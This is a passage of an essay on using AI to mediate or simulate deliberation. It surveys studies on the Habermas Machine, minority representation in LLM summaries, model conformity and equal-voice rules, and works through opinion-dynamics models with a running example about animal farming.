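The attitude experiments measured people's views on policies, so they can't show whether anyone's deeper values changed. Someone who comes to support rent control may have cared about poor tenants all along and only changed her mind about whether it helps them. Idealization is supposed to correct beliefs of that kind. If Marek persuades Ines that farm animals don't matter much, he changes something more basic, and the effect sizes in these experiments are a poor guide to how easily he could do that.

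### How the Habermas Machine works

A mediator is supposed to have no position of its own. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
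2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
4. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the participants vote again.

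Participants preferred the machine's first statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they were not professionals.

Tessler and colleagues measured whose opinions the statements reflected, using software that places each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, this rose to 0.36. The minority therefore had slightly more influence on the final text than its share of the group.

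The participants' own views tended to move the other way. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20–26%. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

A designer who checked only the final statements would think the minority had done well and would miss anyone who had dropped an objection, as Ines did.

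The participants never spoke to one another, so Joan's status and Marek's quick replies would have had little effect. Majorities still gained more often than minorities. This may be because of their numbers or their better arguments, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues think the shifts came from deliberation rather than bias in the AI, because groups whose statements leaned further toward one side did not move significantly further that way. However, the estimated link between the statements' lean and the groups' movement was positive, and it was too imprecise to rule out a modest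 effect. All the groups also had the same mediator.

### The predicted vote

The machine's simulated election is the part most like an idealization, because it uses preferences that a model has predicted. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that this election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people liked. They add that designers could choose a voting rule that gives minorities extra weight. An earlier system could choose among statements by considering only the person who liked each one least.

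Such a rule becomes less fair when the predictions it uses are wrong. Suppose the model has learned mostly from people who eat meat, and guesses that Ines would accept a statement in favor of strict welfare standards. The rule might then give her vote double weight but count it for a statement she rejects. In the experiment, she could have corrected this in her critique, but an imagined Ines whose responses come from the same model would repeat the mistake.

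*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes another objection, made by Volpe, that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think that deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. A mediator that searches for the most widely approved wording might choose one that hides a disagreement.

### Steering people who feel included

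In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations among charities after a five-minute live discussion. In some discussions, an AI facilitator summarized what people said or stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing too early.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but in an exploratory analysis they shifted the amounts for some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. That result needs a further test. Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, mainly because those discussions felt more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally.

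An extrapolator therefore shouldn't treat a participant's feeling of being heard as proof of equal influence. Support for dissenters can also fail to equalize influence. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), most groups still settled on what their senior members preferred.

### Minority opinions in summaries

Nobody in a very large group can read everyone else's opinion, so participants would have to rely on summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025) tested how well 18 language models write such summaries. The researchers collected 300 Americans' answers to each of ten questions on technology, social media and public policy. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions, read summaries by five of the models and rated how well each summary represented their views. The researchers trained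 a small model on these ratings to score many more summaries from 0 to 1.

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority opinions by asking people whether most Americans would disagree with them and by using software to find unusual texts.

| How the researchers identified minorities | Gap in representation: tariffs | Gap in representation: AI |
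|---|---|---|
| People said their own view was uncommon | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the text unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

In both cases, the summaries represented minority opinions less well. Randomly chosen groups of the same size as the software's minorities showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so small group size alone doesn't explain the result. The gaps are small in absolute terms, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall score.

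The two methods mostly picked out different people. Many who thought their view was uncommon had written ordinary but hesitant answers, such as saying they weren't sure what tariffs would do. The software picked out opinions like one person's view that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. A short summary could reasonably leave out either. The scoring model's results also correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48. The study is good evidence of a consistent tilt, but weaker evidence that the summaries left out anything people needed to hear.

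Still, a small bias could matter if people keep reading summaries of earlier summaries. If a view starts with 10% of the space and loses a twentieth of its share each round, it would have about 6% after ten rounds and less than 1% after fifty, even if nobody had argued against it. Adding more opinions would not fix this by itself, since the summaries stopped improving at about 100 opinions.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a remedy in which the model first works out how common each opinion is. This can improve larger models' coverage of minority opinions but is less reliable in smaller models.

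### Do language models give way to a majority?

An extrapolator might also simulate the participants. Researchers have repeated Asch's experiment with language models to see whether the models yield to a group. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one model's conformity rate rose from 32.6% to 69.9% as the number of agents sharing an opinion grew from three to six.

Newer models conform too. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled in a missing word in a sentence 100 times, to establish which words it tended to use. It then chose between two of these words, either alone or after reading that other participants had all picked the one it had used less often.

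When ten others picked that word, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often. The increase was 30 points for a word that the model had never used but that meant nearly the same as its favorite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Adding participants beyond five made little difference.

Switching between two suitable words does no harm, and the models firmly resisted unsuitable ones. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. A simulated Ines might refuse to go straight from a ban on animal farming to welfare standards, but accept an exception for hens, then one for dairy cows, and eventually reach the same position. The experiment did not test such a series, and moral views may not change in the same way as choices of missing words.

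### Allies, experts and stubborn agents

One correct ally reduced conformity among Asch's human participants from about 32% to 5.5%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found no such benefit in language models. The researchers gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the others supposedly belonged to the model's own group, the rate was 16.7%, and adding a correct ally from that group left it almost unchanged at 16.4%. A correct ally from the opposing group raised it to 21.4%.

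Even arbitrary groups reduced conformity, which fell to 4.2% when researchers assigned the model to "Group Blue" and the others to "Group Green". People show this kind of bias too, and more strongly, so simulated people would sometimes resist influence that real people would accept. Asking the models to reason step by step halved ordinary conformity, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. Idealized people would presumably also reason carefully, but the questions in these experiments had answers that reasoning could find.

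Labels that signal status also affect influence. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents persuaded other agents more often when they had the higher status. For one small model, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 30.9%. The difference was smaller for larger models but did not disappear. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that human experts influence models more than other language models do.

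*Belief in Authority* (2026) found that labels such as "expert" changed the outcome even when the researchers controlled what the agents said. The labeled agents mostly held their positions while the others were more flexible. Joan gained influence the same way in DeGroot's model. A simulation could therefore give Joan extra influence just because the label "doctor" makes her simulated version more stubborn than she really is.

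Discussion among models may not make them more accurate, either. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites a finding that most of the reported gains from debates among language models come from taking a majority vote, and that debate alone doesn't raise the expected number of correct answers. If that holds for simulated people, an extrapolator that has them talk to each other could lose minority views without gaining accuracy.

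### When a simulated person replaces a real one

Some systems already let AI speak for people. *Habermolt* (2026) describes one in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf because people have limited time to read and respond. The faults of language models matter less the more closely these representatives match the people they represent.

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview 90 people about the minimum wage and about hiring foreign workers. A language model then predicted each person's position from the interview. On average, 82% of its predictions matched what people had said beforehand. In a separate experiment, 44 students revised policies to win more predicted support. The 82% figure applies to the original policies, so we can't tell from it whether the people interviewed would have supported the students' versions.

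High average accuracy can also hide the loss of a minority's views. Suppose ten people in a hundred want to ban animal farming. A simulator that assigned everyone the majority view would be right 90% of the time but would report no supporters of a ban. A simulator that was wrong about 18% of the people on each side would instead report about 24 supporters, 16 of whom actually oppose a ban.

Simulated people may also resemble one another more than real people do. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape to changing partners over 40 rounds. The agents' descriptions were much more alike than the people's from the beginning, and the agents changed theirs less. When agents made up a third of a group, they supplied 60.7% of the words in its final shared vocabulary. People at first resisted wording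 from partners they thought were AI, but adopted it as it became common.

In another version, the researchers told the agents to hold more firmly to their own wording. The group then agreed less, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final description than on its vocabulary. The agents were describing a shape, so this is only weak evidence about values. But it suggests how a hundred simulated people could act as a bloc if they all came from one model. Their shared assumptions would look like independent agreement, and anyone who already held those assumptions would gain influence.

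A simulated Ines could therefore give way to pressure that the real Ines would resist. The real Ines might take courage from one ally, ignore a job title or notice that Marek's latest small concession would lead to something she refuses to accept. Even a small difference in each conversation would add up. Suppose the real Ines had a 1% chance of giving up her objection in each conversation, and the simulated Ines had a 5% chance. After 50 conversations, the real Ines would have about a 61% chance of still objecting, and the simulated Ines about an 8% chance.

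Researchers could compare the simulated Ines with the real one over the first few conversations and correct the simulation where it went wrong. They could not do this for the years of reflection that follow, because the real Ines will never live through them.

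## Equal voice rules

Even if the extrapolator simulated Ines perfectly, she would still speak slowly, admire Joan and have fewer allies than Marek. A designer might try to correct for this with an equal voice rule, which could equalize any of four things:

- speaking time, so that Ines gets as many minutes as Marek;
- being heard, so that the others attend to her as closely as they attend to him;
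- ability to argue, so that she can defend her view as well as he defends his;
- effect on the outcome, so that her starting view has the same influence weight as his.

Equalizing one of these doesn't guarantee the next. Ines could get her full share of speaking time while Joan just waits for her to finish. She could have everyone's attention and still not think of the reply to Marek's argument about field mice. Even if a skilled advocate gave that reply for her, she might still have less influence than Joan, because she defers to Joan, who doesn't defer to her.

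### Minutes and attention

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, where more than 30,000 people have taken part in discussions. Groups of about 8 to 15 people talk by video without a human moderator. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue that everybody can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, after which the speaker can rejoin at the end. The software privately prompts people who have been silent for about three minutes. Early tests showed a preference for this simple queue over a weighted one that was slightly more equitable but harder to understand.

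People who have equal chances to speak don't all speak for the same amount of time. Kim studied 664 young Americans who used the platform in 2021. After allowing for race and education, men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants and those with more education also spoke longer. On the first day, 61 of 589 participants never spoke.

But the people who spoke longer did not clearly have more influence. Groups moved toward the starting view of their advantaged members in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how Kim defined advantage. On six of eight agenda items, the distance between a participant's opinion and that of the group's most expressive members had no clear independent effect on the participant's final opinion. On the other two, the effects were in opposite directions.

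A time limit can also favor faster speakers. If Marek speaks 160 words a minute and Ines speaks 100, a 45-second turn gives him 120 words and her 75. Lupia and Norton warn that people who willingly follow a group's rules may just be the people those rules suit. An extrapolator could at least let Ines finish her sentence when her time runs out.

Making sure that people listen would be harder. Lupia and Norton point out that common ideals of deliberation include a duty to listen, though not a duty to agree. In practice, people ignore what they have heard before, or listen only to prepare their own answer. Kim cites a study in which identical arguments carried less authority when they came from a character who appeared female. Idealized people might have enough patience and memory to take everything in. An extrapolator could check whether Joan remembers what Ines said, but it would need some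 account of open-mindedness to tell whether Joan seriously considered it.

### Who speaks under unanimity and majority rule

How a group decides can change who speaks, even if nobody regulates speaking. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five. The groups had between zero and five women, and decided either by majority or unanimously. Each group had to choose the fairest way to redistribute money that its members would later earn by doing a task. Members talked for about 25 minutes on average, then voted by secret ballot.

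If everyone in a group of five speaks equally, each person has 20% of the talk. The table shows the average man's share followed by the average woman's.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: man, woman | Unanimity: man, woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8%, 13.0% | 20.5%, 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2%, 16.6% | 21.6%, 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5%, 16.3% | 24.0%, 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3%, 20.4% | 28.9%, 17.8% |

Unanimity helped women who were outnumbered, but not women who were in the majority. A lone woman did 13.0% of the talking under majority rule and 17.9% under unanimity, and the gap between men and women that remained under unanimity was not statistically significant. In groups with four women, the lone man did 18.3% of the talking under majority rule and 28.9% under unanimity.

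Karpowitz and colleagues explain that unanimity makes every vote decisive, so the group has to include whoever is outnumbered. Unanimity raised outnumbered women's speaking time to about an equal share, and outnumbered men's to well above an equal share.

After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. When women were outnumbered, a woman received the most votes in 25% of groups under unanimity and 13% under majority rule. If every member had been equally likely to receive the most votes, the figure would have been about 28%, ignoring ties. When women were the majority, the figures were 53% under unanimity and 73% under majority rule, compared with about 70% if every member had an equal chance.

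Interruptions may be part of the reason. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when there were few women and the group decided by majority rule, women who spoke met more negative interruptions than positive ones. These women then seemed less influential, both to themselves and to others. Positive interruptions outnumbered negative ones when the group needed unanimity or had many women.

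Each combination of rule and gender mix covered only six to ten groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain. All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, and SSRC's overview of this research, *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, says other social inequalities need study too. Karpowitz and colleagues also recorded people's opinions before and after the discussion, but they report results on who spoke and who seemed influential, not on whose opinions changed.

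Ines is outnumbered because of her opinion, so the results may not carry over to her. If they do, she would say more under a unanimity rule. But Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity may also pressure a minority to go along with the group, as often happens to dissenting jurors. So Ines might speak for longer and still be more likely to give up her view.

### An equally good advocate for everyone

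To equalize persuasive ability, a designer could give each person an equally skilled AI advocate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) propose something similar in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They want everyone to have an equal opportunity to contribute and be heard, and suggest that AI could help people express positions they struggle to put into words. They do not test whether such help would equalize influence.

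An advocate would probably have to speak for Ines rather than just coach her, since the champion debaters who practiced against an AI for about eight hours still persuaded people less than it did. An advocate could give the reply about field mice as soon as Marek finished speaking. Advocates could also reduce the majority's advantage in finding arguments, and would eliminate it if each could find all the good arguments for its side.

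But the majority would still have ninety advocates and the minority ten. Listeners would hear each of the majority's arguments nine times as often, which would sway them unless they ignored repetition. Some positions would also be harder to defend than others, even with equally skilled advocates. Ines's main evidence is what she felt in the slaughterhouse, and her advocate might turn it into a principle about animal rights because principles are easier to argue for. Since she would hear more from her advocate than from anyone else, she might come to believe the principle, and her values would then have changed before Marek spoke.

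If all the advocates came from the same model, they would also share its blind spots, and neither side would hear an argument the model couldn't think of.

### Giving everyone the same influence weight

In DeGroot's model of repeated averaging, equal effect has an exact condition. In a group of n people, it means that everyone's influence weight is 1/n. The weights have to satisfy pW = p, where p is the list of influence weights and W is the table of trust. Putting 1/n in for every weight gives, for each person j:

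(1/n) × (W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ) = 1/n

The sum in brackets is the total trust that person j receives, including her trust in herself, and it must equal 1 for every person. Conversely, if everyone in a group that is sure to reach agreement receives a total of 1, all the influence weights are 1/n.

Joan received 1.6 in total trust, 0.8 from herself and 0.4 each from Ines and Marek, while Ines and Marek received 0.7 each. A rule could equalize their influence by making the other two admire Joan less, or by leaving their admiration unchanged and making Joan listen to them more. If Joan gave herself 0.2 of her trust and the others 0.4 each, everyone would receive exactly 1. The three would then settle at 33.3, the average of their starting views, instead of 66.7.

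A rule for equal effect therefore has to control how much people trust one another, and limits on speaking time can't do that. An extrapolator might be able to adjust people's trust directly, but it would then override Ines's judgment about whose opinion deserves respect.

Even when everyone has equal influence, a larger group has more influence in total. If each of 100 people has an influence weight of 1/100, a group of ninety has 90% of the total influence. This follows from equality between persons, which does not protect the other ten from being outnumbered.

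### Persons and viewpoints

A designer could instead give each viewpoint equal weight. If the ninety want no rules on animal farming and the ten want a ban, each side would have half the influence on the result. Each supporter of a ban would then count as much as nine opponents.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one viewpoint. The ninety might say that some of them oppose rules because they want to protect farmers' freedom, and others because they want to keep food cheap. That makes three viewpoints, and the ban's share falls from a half to a third. If the ninety divide into nine viewpoints, the ban gets a tenth, the same share it had when each person counted equally. The ten could respond by dividing too, and everyone would have a reason to invent distinctions. Even honest people could find them, since almost any two people disagree about something.

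Giving viewpoints equal weight makes more sense for deciding what people hear than for deciding what the AI does. An argument doesn't get better because more people hold it, so listeners have no reason to hear it again for each person who does. The Stanford platform applies this idea in some of its prompts to quiet participants, which mention the argument the group has discussed least. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that an AI bot can bring more arguments into online discussions, and that telling people it is an AI makes no significant difference. But on the Stanford platform, organizers approve the list of arguments in advance, and someone has to decide which arguments belong on it and whether two similar points count as one.

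### Choosing which comments people read

With millions of participants, people can read only a small selection of what others write, and the most popular comments may all come from the same majority. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 60 people who approve one set of ten comments and 40 who approve a completely different ten. If a website shows the ten comments with the most approvals, the 40 see nothing they agree with. A proportional selection would take six comments from the first set and four from the second.

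Revel and colleagues use a weaker requirement called justified representation. Suppose a website has n users and shows k comments. In any group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment, at least one member must approve of a comment the website shows. This doesn't require data on anyone's race, religion or politics, because users' approvals determine the groups.

The researchers tested this on comments from two online sessions about campus protests, each with about 300 people. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments, first without the requirement and then with it. They counted a person as unrepresented if that person approved of none of the eight.

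| How the researchers scored comments | Unrepresented without the requirement | Unrepresented with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% |
| Lowest approval rate among left, center and right | 15% | 4% |
| Software rating of qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% |

Dropping the requirement raised the selected comments' total scores by only about 5%, 6% and 18% respectively. The difference could be much larger in theory, but it is small when opinions fall into a few clusters. The experiment only reordered old comments, and nobody read the new selections. Participants had voted on just a few comments each, so a model predicted the rest of their votes. If its predictions were poor for people with unusual views, the results would overstate how well those people were represented.

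Justified representation would protect Ines less than it seems to. With eight comments, the guarantee covers only groups of at least 12.5%, so ten people in a hundred who want to ban animal farming would be guaranteed nothing. With ten comments, they would just qualify. But if one of them also approved of a popular comment calling for larger cages, the whole group would count as represented, and nobody would have to read a comment in favor of a ban.

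*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a stronger rule, proportional ranking, which keeps a group's share of the top places as close as possible to its share of participants. If the ten agreed on enough comments, they would get about one of the top ten places and two of the top twenty.

None of these rules ensures that people see every viewpoint. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, note that justified representation can leave out a very original but unpopular opinion. They compare it with a rule that covers the range of opinions, however few people hold them, and with their own method, which divides people evenly among the selected opinions and avoids near-duplicates. On two controversial questions about protests, their method usually left the fewest people unrepresented when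 only two or three opinions could be selected, but no rule was best by every measure.

Hafid and colleagues treat two opinions as near-duplicates if nearly the same people approve and disapprove of them, so people gain little by rewording a popular comment. But a group could get around this by agreeing to split its votes between two versions. The method can also merge opinions that differ. "Animals suffer on farms" and "killing animals is wrong" might have exactly the same supporters, but Marek's farmer, by treating his cows kindly, addresses only the first.

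### Should better arguments count for more?

A rule that gave everyone's opinion equal effect would stop people from learning from whoever is right. Suppose five friends have a restaurant bill of $130, but four of them forget the wine and think it is $100. If all five opinions must have equal weight, the group settles on the average, $106, even after the fifth friend points out the mistake.

Equal effect also leaves little reason to have the conversation. In the averaging model, equal influence weights always produce the plain average of the starting views, which the AI could calculate without letting anyone talk. Ines would then keep her objection. Someone who thinks there is no moral truth might be less troubled by the restaurant example, since nobody's basic values would be closer to a correct answer. But people can still be wrong about facts or contradict themselves, and they would want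 someone who noticed these mistakes to have more influence.

Defenders of equal voice rules can reply that the rules should give everyone a fair chance to make a case and leave listeners free to decide what to accept. Revel and colleagues describe a similar development among deliberative theorists, who have come to see equality as an equal opportunity for political influence. On this view, Ines has no complaint if the others hear the best version of her case and reject it.

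Some evidence suggests that free uptake favors people who give reasons. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, used a language model to code 6,232 statements from the same 2021 event that Kim studied. When a group's members expressed more support for a proposal, the group's opinions tended to move toward it, and this link was stronger when people backed up what they said. Saying something new did not strengthen the link in the same way. The opinions of people who hadn't spoken on a topic moved too, though slightly less clearly.

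This is encouraging, but the study was observational, so something else may have caused the shifts. The measure of justification also counted examples and anecdotes, whether or not they supported a sound argument, so Marek's story about a kind farmer would probably have scored well. Kim found that men, white participants and more educated people gave more justified arguments, yet groups moved toward these participants' starting views only about half the time, perhaps because they often disagreed with one another. If all the practiced speakers had agreed, free uptake might have favored them much more.

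If people are free to decide which arguments they accept, they can still defer to Joan because she is a doctor. Giving each person an equal number of turns also still favors the majority. In 40 minutes of 45-second turns, a group of ten has time for about 53 turns. If Ines is alone in her view, she gets about five turns and the other nine get about 48 between them.

The best combination may be to give each distinct argument a full hearing, provide everyone with an able advocate, and count people equally in the final vote. The ninety could still divide their position into nine, but that would get them a longer hearing and no extra votes. The extrapolator would have to decide which arguments are distinct, and its mistakes could favor one side. Ines would have a much better chance of being heard than she had in her conversation with Marek and Joan, but she could still change her mind before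 the vote and vote with them.

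## Insulating minority views

An equal voice rule gives Ines a better hearing, but it doesn't stop the others from changing her mind. Insulation limits how far, or how early, they can do so. An extrapolator could have her reflect alone before she meets anyone, or let her talk first with people who share her view. Once she joins the others, it could keep pulling her back toward her starting view, or screen the arguments she hears. It could also leave the conversation alone and record what she thought beforehand.

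### Thinking alone first

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in sessions of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average estimate, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They were paid only for accuracy, not for agreeing.

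When the students could see other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The students still grew more confident. The true answer also tended to lie closer to the edge of their range than before, so the final estimates alone were a worse guide to the truth. If the same thing happens with values, an extrapolator can't take Ines's growing confidence during a conversation as a sign that she is getting closer to the right answer.

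Exchanging reasons may work better than exchanging numbers. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, gave American students 16 similar questions. After answering privately, some students discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, then answered privately again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the researchers paid them for their own accuracy or the group's. Students who worked alone did not improve on any. This might be a reason to let Ines hear other people's arguments without telling her how many people hold each view. However, the students who talked saw one another's estimates as well as their reasons, so the experiment can't show which helped.

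Neither experiment tests whether it helps to think alone first, because all participants in both gave a private answer before seeing anyone else's. Studies of the Delphi method come closer. In this method, a moderator collects people's private judgments and reasons, shares them anonymously and lets people revise, over several rounds. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review in which it did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies and tied in two. But the method differs from ordinary discussion in several ways, including anonymity.

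Later research suggests that the pattern of influence also matters. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, questioned the long-standing theory that accurate groups need independent or diverse opinions. According to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, people in their experiment estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Communication improved the group's estimates in decentralized networks and worsened them in centralized ones.

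Centralized influence can help, though. One of the Zurich questions was about the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometer. Half of the first guesses were 130 or lower, but a few enormous ones pulled the average up to 2,644. In a case like this, a group that follows one member chosen at random will probably do better than a group that takes the plain average. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that centralized influence tended to help when the first estimates included extreme values, and decentralized influence when they did not.

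*The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022), a review, recommends slowing communication down for harder problems. In simulations, a group in which everyone sees everyone else's work quickly settles on the first decent solution. If ideas have to pass through several people, the group takes a little longer but often finds a better solution, because uncommon ideas have time to develop before the popular one replaces them. Ines's view needs that kind of time. But the simulated problem-solvers could see how well each solution performed, which people comparing moral views can't do.

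If Ines thinks alone first, she might find a reply to Marek's argument about field mice before she hears the argument. But in DeGroot's model of repeated averaging, the delay changes where the conversation ends only if it changes her view or her trust in Joan.

### A lasting pull toward the starting view

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed DeGroot's model so that people never entirely let go of their first view. In each round, a person mixes what she hears with the view she started with:

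x(t+1) = (1 − a) W x(t) + a x(0)

The symbols are the same as in DeGroot's model, except for a, the weight on the starting view. With a = 0 the two models are the same, and with a = 1 nobody changes their view.

In this example, the three friends have the same trust as before, and each friend's number is the priority they give cheap food over animal welfare. Joan starts at 100, while Ines and Marek start at 0. If everyone gives half weight to their starting view in each round, Joan is at 90 after one round and the others are at 20. Joan eventually settles at 87.5 and the others at 25. Ines then hears a weighted average of 0.4 × 87.5 + 0.6 × 25 = 50, and averaging this with her starting view of 0 gives 25 again.

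| Weight on starting view | Joan | Ines and Marek | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 0.1 | 71.9 | 56.3 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 25 | 45.8 |
| 0.9 | 97.9 | 4.2 | 35.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 33.3 |

With equal influence weights, the average would be 33.3, so giving the starting view half weight removes a little over 60% of Joan's extra influence. Removing all of it would mean that nobody learns from anyone else.

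The minority of ten would gain more. In DeGroot's model, if 100 people trust one another equally and ten start at 100 and ninety at 0, they all end up at 10. If everyone instead puts half weight on their starting view, the ten settle at 55 and the ninety at 5. There would still be a distinct minority for an aggregation rule to protect, although none of its members would still want a full ban.

People seem to have some of this attachment already. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments with small and medium-size groups have confirmed the Friedkin–Johnsen model, unlike most such models. But in the usual version, the people who trust themselves most are also the most attached to their starting views. If Joan's weight on her starting view is 0.8, the same as her trust in herself, and the others' is 0.5, the three settle at 96.6,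 27.6 and 27.6. Their average rises to 50.6. An extrapolator that relied on natural attachment would therefore protect confident people best.

It also matters which view counts as the starting one. Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, study a series of discussions in which each begins where the last one ended. Suppose the three friends hold such a series, each always giving half weight to the view they brought to that day's discussion. The gap between Joan and the others shrinks by 37.5% each time. After ten discussions all three are within a point of 66.7, which is where they would have ended with no insulation. To protect Ines over a long reflection, the weight would have to be on the view she held before the first discussion.

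That would also preserve her mistakes. Joan started out believing that animals barely feel pain, and giving that belief half the weight would leave her half wrong however good the evidence was. The extrapolator could apply the pull only to her values and let her factual beliefs change freely. But Joan may rank cheap food first partly because of what she believes about pain, so the extrapolator would have to work out how much of her ranking comes from the mistake.

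### Talking first with allies

Political theorists call discussion among like-minded people enclave deliberation. One benefit for a small group is time to develop its case. In the example with fifty good arguments on each side, the ten people who wanted a ban initially came up with about nine of their fifty. If each of them thought of one argument at random in every session, they would have about 43 after ten sessions on their own, roughly as many as the ninety had after one session.

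Meeting with allies first also seemed to help the dissenters in the mock-jury experiment on the death penalty and the like-minded groups in Winterthur. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether those who keep a minority view through the first mixed discussion still hold it after many more.

An enclave can also make its members more extreme, as happened in Colorado. One remedy is to bring in the views of people who are absent. Fulay and Roy tried this at a three-day assembly on campus sustainability with 19 students, nearly all of whom already cared about the subject. An AI tool transcribed their discussions, invented people whom the decisions might affect, such as the owner of a small local business, and wrote objections from their point of view. The students said this brought up points they had missed, and some groups added questions about costs for small businesses to their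 list for an expert panel. But one student warned that such a tool could "stifle diverse voices" by standing in for real people. Fulay and Roy add that language models tend to represent minority opinions less accurately and can caricature them. Their study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool made any student's views less extreme.

Influence can also be unequal within an enclave. If one of the ten supporters of a ban became an organizer through whom all the others talked, her influence weight within the enclave would be about 36%, compared with 1% in the full group of 100 equals.

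The people most at risk are those who disagree with their own side. Suppose one of the ten thinks it is fine to keep hens for eggs. Most people in the full group would agree with her, but in the enclave she is alone against nine people whose good opinion she probably values. By the time the two groups meet, she may have given up this view, and the extrapolator would record the minority as unanimous. The extrapolator could let her leave the enclave whenever she liked, but she might stay if leaving felt like betraying her friends.

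### An AI that disagrees on purpose

Another approach is to keep everyone together and weaken the pressure to agree. Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the majority, but the others may resent that person or not take the objections seriously. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave the job to an AI in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*.

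The experiment put 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chatted online about decisions such as whom to promote. The instructions steered the seniors toward a safe choice and the junior toward a bold one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Every group made one decision without the AI and one with it. About every eight messages, the AI summarized the majority's view without showing it to the group, then posted a gentle question or counterargument.

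People were more satisfied with the AI present. Juniors' ratings of the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale, and seniors' ratings rose too. Juniors' sense that they could safely disagree rose only from 3.67 to 4.08, a change that was not statistically significant. One junior said it felt less lonely to have another dissenter around.

Lee and colleagues do not report how many decisions the AI changed. They think it worked mainly by improving the atmosphere, and one junior doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome would be the same. So the experiment shows that people liked these discussions better, but not that the minority had more influence on the result.

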